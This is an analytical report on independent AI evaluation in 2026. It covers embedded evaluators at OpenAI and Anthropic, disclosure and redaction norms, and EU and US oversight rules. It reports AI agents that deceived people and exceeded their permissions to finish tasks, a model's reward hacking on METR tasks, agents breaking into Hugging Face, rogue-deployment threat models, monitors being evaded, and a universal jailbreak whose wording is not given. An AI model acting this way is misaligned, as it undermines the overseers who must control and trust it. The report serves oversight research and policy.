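Evaluators who can publish whatever they like may still leave out what readers need. AEF-1, a checklist of minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, concentrates on the circumstances in which evaluators work. SecureBio, which helped write the checklist, cites sufficient access and resources as an example of these conditions. SecureBio meets that condition by testing model versions as close as possible to the product, with the same tools and settings. It also publishes its own reports separately from the developer's when it thinks transparency requires them, as it did for GPT-5.5.

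Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 sometimes asks evaluators to disclose what it should prohibit. For example, an evaluator must disclose that a competitor of the tested company owns a stake in the evaluator, but the standard does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Disclosure helps readers discount a biased report, but it does not reveal tests that the evaluator chose not to run.

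In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum goes further on publication. It asks that evaluators have full editorial control and that companies encourage them to share where they disagree with one another or with company staff. It also wants evaluators to disclose their access and the terms of the evaluation, which they cannot do if their contract requires them to keep its terms secret.

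*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), focuses more on how to interpret results. It recommends that evaluators state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any relationship with the developer. It also recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval, the range within which the score would probably fall on similar questions. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

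OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how a test's setup affects which claims it can support. A test of what a model can do at its best should use the strongest realistic setup, including good tools and a generous computing budget. A comparison of two models should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. A test of safeguards should match the effort of a realistic attacker. If a report doesn't explain which kind of test it attempted, readers may mistake a low score from a weak setup for the limit of the model's ability.

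Computing budgets can greatly change a test's result. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where possible. At $10 an attempt, even an attack that works only once in 50 attempts costs about $500 per success, which many criminals could afford.

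Reports should also explain how evaluators checked whether the model cheated. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of its successes, and without those the estimate fell to about six hours. A reader who saw only one figure would have little idea how much the estimate depended on the reviewers' judgement.

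The playbook gives sound advice on method, but it recommends reporting these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI largely decides what is confidential in tests of its own models. The playbook's list of what to report also omits who paid the evaluator and whether the developer removed anything. ISED's guidance covers the relationship with the developer, and AEF-1 covers the working conditions, so evaluators would do best to follow all three when writing a report.

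Short summaries in system cards also need a standard. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one for how developers' model reports describe tests of chemical and biological dangers. They want readers to learn what each test covered, how the testers ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions.

### What evaluators should keep back

Some findings would do harm if evaluators published them in full. ISED advises withholding data that could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, as well as jailbreak methods that would amount to instructions for attackers. It also advises keeping a large share of test questions private, so that later models can't train on them.

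ISED distinguishes between three audiences. The developer may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public should get enough to understand and assess the result, such as how the evaluators built and checked a dataset, and perhaps some invented examples.

Evaluators can publish alarming results with little risk if they leave out the details an attacker would need. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden hacking advice for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then built software that reused the method throughout a long task. OpenAI's playbook describes this work but omits the wording of the jailbreak, so readers learn that skilled people could defeat the safeguards without learning much that would help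 an attacker.

Security is therefore a reason to withhold the working details of an attack, but rarely a reason to withhold the fact that it exists, how often it succeeds, how much harm it could do or whether the developer has fixed it. The case for withholding details also sometimes weakens over time. Once a developer has blocked a jailbreak, its wording is dangerous only if it still works on other models, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous indefinitely.

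Trade secrets deserve less protection than weapons instructions, because publishing them mainly hurts the company that owns them. A developer can reasonably remove the size of its computing cluster from a report on deceptive behaviour, since readers don't need it to judge the deception. If the secret is what makes the evaluator think the model is dangerous, the public should at least know how dangerous she thinks it is and that the report omits her main evidence. A developer that merely finds a result embarrassing has no good reason to remove it.

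## Evaluators working inside the companies

Redaction rights matter more when evaluators see more, and in the autumn of 2026 a few evaluators began to get extensive access. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works on a developer's premises and in its systems, usually for weeks or months. In September Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz writes that Sam Altman responded on September 12 by promising the same at OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

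The phrase "employee-level access" has no agreed meaning. A researcher at an AI company can typically try unreleased models, read colleagues' messages and ask the engineer who built a system how it works. An evaluator who could do all that would find problems she hadn't known to ask about. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, so each company and evaluator had to negotiate what a promise of employee-level access meant.

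Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the document first defines two terms. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and states what risk remains. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence supports its safety cases, whether its staff follow the conditions in them, and whether its training methods reward deception.

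A company's claims give evaluators something definite to disprove. If a company claims that its monitors cover every internal use of a model, a single unmonitored use refutes it. But because the company writes the claims, an evaluator who tests only those may miss a danger that nobody at the company thought of. Ahmad seems to have seen this problem, since she also wanted assessors to "identify risks we may have missed".

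### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table sets out what OpenAI agreed with each. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.

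| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? |
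| Duration | Four months, with six staff | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | Continuing collaboration |
| Models and records | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; visible reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety cases | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
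| Contact with staff | Pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | As the assessment requires, under OpenAI's general terms | Terms list no interviews | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings |
| Payment | Apollo normally charges a market fee | METR takes no money from AI companies | None, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Mowshowitz likens the work to a contract job |
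| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's general terms, including a disclosure period | One report under Transluce's editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Some findings as the work progresses |
| Appeals | OpenAI's general dispute process | OpenAI's general dispute process | OpenAI contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's general dispute process |

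These terms are better for Apollo and Transluce than those in the contracts OpenAI published in 2025, which required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. The evaluators also have more time. Apollo had four months for this pilot, compared with the three days it spent on GPT-6 Astra in September.

Unlike the others, Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which may make the models safer but gives the public little independent judgement of them. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, so Goodfire is presumably not desperate to please OpenAI. Even so, the programme is better described as three outside assessments and one technical partnership.

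Transluce has published the most complete terms. It needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Whom evaluators may talk to

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

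None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system its staff use. A written policy might require every experiment to run under a monitor, while Slack messages might show that someone switched the monitor off for a weekend because it kept crashing. An evaluator who saw only the policy would have no reason to suspect this. Von Arx considered the lack of Slack access a glaring omission for people who were supposed to have the same access as employees.

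OpenAI has a fair reason to hesitate to give evaluators access to its internal messages, since a large company's messages contain trade secrets, legal advice and private remarks about colleagues. As a compromise, it could let evaluators search only the channels used by the teams they are assessing, and log every search. The evaluators would still see how those teams talk about a problem among themselves.

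Apollo also needs OpenAI's help to publish what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October, Apollo can't publish that based on the conversation alone. It has to confirm it independently, for example from the monitor's records, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

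This rule protects OpenAI from a report based on gossip or one person's misunderstanding. But it also makes some facts harder to report, mainly those that only people know, such as whether a manager brushed aside a warning, because they leave few records and the company has the least reason to confirm them. The engineer may also keep quiet if she expects Apollo to ask her employer to confirm her remark, because in a small team her managers could easily guess who made it.

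### The dismissals and staff candour

OpenAI's employees had recent reason to be careful. On October 1, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

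In an open letter on October 8, the three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". It denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns, as CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) also reports.

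Outsiders can't settle who is right, because that depends on exactly what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treated the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, reached that view when the public didn't know what the disputed material contained. If the researchers broke a clear rule, most companies would have dismissed them too. Developers won't admit evaluators if their own staff pass those evaluators secrets without permission.

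The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. An engineer who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong, or whether they did anything wrong, will probably be more cautious than the rules require. The only direct evidence of such fear is the letter, whose writers had an obvious interest in making the point, and nobody has surveyed the staff.

Fear and a list of approved contacts could together greatly reduce an evaluator's chance of learning about a problem. Suppose ten engineers know about a weak safeguard, and each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If she talks to all ten, she has an 89% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If fear lowers each engineer's chance of mentioning it to 5%, her chance falls to 40%. If the company also lets her talk to only two of the ten, it falls to about 10%.

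A list of approved contacts might make those on it more candid, however, since they know the company allows them to talk. Without one, an employee has to guess what she may tell a visitor, and the dismissals show that she could lose her job if she guesses wrong. People left off the list are worse off than before, because someone with an alarming story must now either persuade OpenAI to approve the conversation or risk having it in secret.

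### Internal-only models and the right to report refusals

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models, so its public report will cover only released ones. This restriction is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an internal model. If Transluce found that an internal model routinely deceived OpenAI's engineers, the public would not learn of it from the report.

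Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that is outside the company's management. The committee's members can ask executives what they did about a problem, but they belong to the same organisation, and nobody outside it would know whether they had asked.

In return, Transluce may publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain its conditions and limits, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". For example, if Transluce asked for the transcripts of OpenAI's internal coding agents and OpenAI refused, readers would know that a good result on deception did not cover those agents. A developer also has to consider how readers will view each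 refusal once it is published.

A list of refused requests leaves out anything the evaluators didn't know to ask for, and no contract can fix that. METR's investigators at OpenAI realised they needed more data only after analysing the first batch. Evaluators who can't interview staff or read internal messages will know of fewer things to ask for.

### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

Within three weeks, Apollo Research had used its right to speak publicly. In late September, it had argued that meaningful outside testing needs evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. The November pilot offered less, and EconoTimes reported that Apollo had said the pilot's terms fell short of a credible embedded evaluation. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's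 training".

In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, responded by calling the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence OpenAI's decision while the two sides were still talking. Those talks were continuing as of December 5.

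Both statements could be accurate. Meinke was describing how OpenAI had interpreted the agreement, and Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to add more later. But in its November announcement, OpenAI promised access in the first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which is hard to reconcile with Meinke's description. The word "selected" lets OpenAI choose, but "models" is plural, so it is hard to read the promise as covering only part of one model's training.

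In a memo, Nightingale said the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November, which was itself less than Altman had promised, and judged it "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale had criticised the pilots from the start, so it wasn't neutral, but its judgement is easy to check against the four questions Apollo set out to answer: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens while OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Records from one part of one model's training might help with the first and last questions, but they can't show how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them.

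Even for the first question, a clean result from such a small sample would mean little. Suppose Apollo initially thinks there is a 20% chance that exactly one of ten equally suspect parts of a model's training encourages subversion. If it examines one part perfectly and finds nothing, its estimate should fall only to about 18%. Finding a problem would be more informative, because one bad part is enough to show that OpenAI's training can go wrong in this way.

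A narrow scope is reasonable if the conclusion is equally narrow. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will also cover only one training run, but the question is about that run. OpenAI chose its largest run for the assessment, and METR can set its own priorities within it. Apollo is trying to answer a broad question with access that it describes as narrow.

OpenAI has more at stake than Apollo's two reports. Faisal points out that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate leading models, and has offered outside evaluators like Apollo as the alternative. Apollo depended on OpenAI for access, but this gave it some power in the dispute, which it was willing to use.

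### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic let evaluators in gradually. In the first half of 2026, a METR researcher spent some weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. A larger METR team worked there from August 12 to October 29, starting before Anthropic made its pledge. In October, Anthropic gave six METR evaluators "employee-like access".

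The August team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

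### What METR has found from inside

METR has produced two substantial reports using inside access. The first, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

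According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence on ability came partly from eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents were good at long engineering projects whose results were easy to check, and much weaker at tasks that needed stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of an opponent. The evidence on motive included incidents that the companies had reported to METR privately, which no customer could have supplied. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks,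 or to appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The Hugging Face break-in two months later, which arose from impossible tasks, fitted this pattern fairly well. It did not meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

METR also examined the companies' monitoring systems and found that they caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. The researcher inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, got past the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR thought doing the same would be very hard for the models of the time, because they needed to reason in writing, where monitors could read their plans.

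METR says the breadth and depth of its access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But its confidence in monitoring still rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, perhaps without the knowledge of the person who answered METR's question, the reasoning would be a less reliable guide to what the model was doing.

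METR's second report, published in November, measured how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the METR staff who worked on it thought the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look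 too fast, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Inside access mattered most for explaining the acceleration. Anyone can compare the scores of released models, but an outsider who saw them rise faster would have to guess whether Anthropic had simply used more computing power. METR saw Anthropic's training compute data and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing or assisting research, though other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

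METR could not judge how far these results apply to work without clear right answers. This is a large gap because much of research is deciding what to try next, which no test score measures well. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up is also closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

The findings were reported more widely than their qualifications. AP (2026) led with the news that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, although METR's statement covered only well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more powerful AI by itself, less than a year away, but he allowed that the estimates might be wrong or that progress might hit a bottleneck. NPR reported that the assessment had led to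 calls for new regulation.

### Whether access is evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* appeared in September 2026, soon after the companies' pledges, and discussed how to make sure the promised access produces useful results. The warning in its title is sound, because a company can announce that evaluators are working in its offices before they have found anything.

The cases since then show several ways that access can fail to give evaluators or the public the evidence they need. Apollo may have six capable people inside OpenAI and still be unable to answer its questions if they can see only one part of one model's training. Transluce may learn a great deal about an internal model that it can't tell the public. METR read the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic's research, but published its conclusions without most of it. All of this access gives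 the companies and evaluators some evidence, but everyone else has to rely on their accounts, which are only as reliable as the people giving them.

A careful evaluator's account is still useful, and the objection goes too far if it is taken to mean that deep access makes little difference. METR could warn readers that Anthropic's public Risk Report sounded more certain than the private one only because it had seen both.

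Access is most useful to the public when evaluators can check a company's statements against evidence the company didn't prepare for them. METR could compare what Anthropic's staff said about their speed with data on scores and compute. It had less evidence for checking the four companies' assurances about how they had trained their models' reasoning, although training records could in principle have confirmed or contradicted those assurances. A developer that wants people to believe its assurances should therefore let evaluators choose some of the records at random and say publicly how many of those they received.

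## Laws and pledges that require openness

OpenAI gave Apollo Research access voluntarily, so when Apollo found that access too narrow, its main remedy was to complain publicly. If the law required access, an evaluator in that position would have somebody to appeal to. How much such a law helps depends on which developers must give access and to whom, what evaluators may examine, whether researchers are protected from retaliation, and what happens to a company that refuses.

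The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The table compares it with the EU's powers under its AI Act, a California law and three nominally voluntary US federal arrangements.

| | Who lets whom in | To what | Protection for researchers | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signatories admit evaluators they select | New models before release; released models, including versions with few safeguards | No legal or technical retaliation if evaluators meet five conditions | Questions, and possibly an investigation, from the European Commission |
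| EU AI Act powers (from August 2026) | Developers admit the Commission or experts it appoints | The model and, if necessary, its source code | Not aimed at researchers | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Nobody has to admit anyone | Published reports only | Some employees, but no outsiders | Penalty of up to $1 million for a missing or false report |
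| White House commitments (2023) | Signatories admit red teamers they select | Models more powerful than those of mid-2023 | Bounties, but no safe harbour | No formal penalty |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Developers that agree admit the US government | Top models, up to 30 days before release | Not aimed at researchers | No formal penalty |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies hire outside auditors | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | Not aimed at researchers | No formal penalty |

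### What evaluators can ask for in Europe

The Code sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs agrees to have independent external evaluators test new models for systemic risks, as well as running its own tests. Systemic risks are dangers from highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The company has to give the evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, longer than the two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported as their longest in 2026.

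The duty continues after release, when signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its visible reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, so people without connections at least know how they will be judged.

The Code gives these evaluators a legal and technical safe harbour. The company promises not to retaliate against them for testing or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of a finding, except in exceptional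 cases where a longer wait is necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is six weeks, less than half the 90 days common in security research.

This promise appears among the rules for released models. Evaluators who test a model before release usually sign confidentiality agreements, which the Code leaves in force. Under the Code, companies should pass the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow and while the evaluators keep control over publication. An evaluator bound by a contract like those OpenAI published in 2025 would therefore get less help from the Code than one who starts work after release.

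The promise also seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has admitted. The researcher with the invented teenager would have to apply, and the company could reply that her subject isn't a systemic risk. She could argue that bad advice to distressed teenagers threatens public health, which the Code lists among the types of risk to consider. But the risks it tells every signatory to assess are ones like cyberattacks and mass manipulation. If the company turned her down, its ordinary terms of service would apply to her.

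### Room for minimal compliance

Under the Code, evaluators get activations, gradients and other technical details only "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what developers of such models accept as best. If no developer lets outsiders see activations, a company can argue that withholding them is best practice.

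Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels partly to fill this gap. They match Level 1 to best practice, Level 2 to the state of the art and Level 3 to more innovative methods. The Commission has no duty to adopt their reading, but the AI Office could use it to ask why evaluators of a model with a large jump in ability got only Level 1.

Under the Code, a company can skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption makes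 sense for small, cheap models, but it will rarely help a developer with a new flagship, because flagships now score far above anything from early 2025. Its weakness is that only known differences count, so a company that has never looked for scheming in either model can still meet the second condition.

Another exemption covers companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. They must start searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so some companies will need this exemption. But a company could offer terms that no reputable evaluator would accept and then report that it found nobody.

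These compromises followed a long argument. The think tank interface, which supported compulsory outside assessment before release, called this requirement arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process and described growing opposition from industry. Some in the industry wanted to encourage outside assessment only where a company lacked the expertise to do the work itself. The final text has no exemption for companies with in-house expertise, so they also have to look for outside assessors.

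The evaluators must be qualified, have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and reach their conclusions free from its control. The Code doesn't specify what share of income from one developer would make an evaluator dependent, though half would probably be too much and a twentieth probably wouldn't. Since the developer still chooses the evaluators, the incentive that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat remains.

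### What the Commission can do about a refusal

Signing the Code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but they can argue that their own tests are enough because the AI Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". The firm duty to admit outside evaluators therefore applies only to companies that chose to sign.

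The Commission's own powers apply to all developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an account in the Chinese business press, reports that the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct problems. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public and for confidential tips from people who work with developers. An evaluator whom a signatory had shut out could file a complaint, though the Office would decide whether to act. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

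The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Apollo assigned six people for four months to a single pilot at OpenAI. If all 36 worked only on assessments of that size, the unit could finish about 18 a year. It also has to read documents and answer complaints, so it will have to choose its cases carefully.

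Disclosure rules did not keep the EU well informed before the Commission gained the power to fine companies. The Code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's part in it. Yet Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports. The break-in happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission could issue fines, so it is weak evidence of how companies will behave now.

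### What California kept of its experts' advice

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models, and asked a group of academics for advice instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more about their models and outsiders can check what they publish. It named third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections as key instruments, and supported safe harbours for evaluators. Two of the contributors, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, had also co-written the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, so the report is better evidence that the idea had reached policymakers than that a new group had arrived at it independently.

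Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the report appeared. The law kept the report's advice on publication and whistleblowers but dropped the safe harbour. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that gave no outside evaluators access could apparently comply by saying so.

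Even that lets a customer comparing two models see that outsiders tested only one, and the state can seek penalties for a false answer. The law also lets a company remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but the company has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. This description resembles the notices that METR negotiated for its reports, except that the company writes it.

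The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and only when they report their concerns to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The rules would not protect an engineer who told an Apollo evaluator about a broken monitor.

### Federal pledges from 2023 to 2026

Seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. They promised internal and external red teaming of new models, and bounties, contests or prizes for people who reported weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. They set no level of access for outside testers and did not protect researchers from bans or lawsuits. Early in 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that five of the seven companies still offered little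 such protection.

No authority could force the companies to keep these promises, although the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to give the government their red-teaming results. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

Trump's June 2026 order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the Code's suggestion, but "up to" allows for far fewer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to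 make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

A developer that declines to take part in the framework breaks no rule, but it has seen what the government can do to a model it is unhappy about. That pressure probably secures access for government testers more reliably than the 2023 pledges did for outside red teamers. It does not help independent researchers, who cannot threaten developers with export controls.

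The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, is another set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are settled, and an auditor who later applies them strictly may find that the contract assumed less demanding ones.

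The Accord lets companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat let its factories do. How much the audits reveal will depend largely on whether the task force that set the deadlines also asks for spot checks, and on what the auditors may publish. The task force has been willing to make demands, and said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### How Washington kept models from British testers

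Governments can also keep evaluators from testing models. In early September 2026, Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

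On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats this as the institute's second setback in a month. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Both companies declined to comment.

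A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That aim is sensible if a model can find unpatched security holes, and it justifies a short head start for the Americans. The delay would do little harm to the British tests if the companies postponed the release by the same number of days. Otherwise, the British lose a day of testing before release for each day of the American head start.

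The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's unbroken record of testing Anthropic's models until September, unless the Americans had previously finished early enough for the institute to test them too.

Once the September 22 models were public, the institute could at least query them as a customer. It presumably could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, since only American organisations had it. The institute had been testing models by voluntary agreement, so it had no right it could enforce against the companies, let alone another government.

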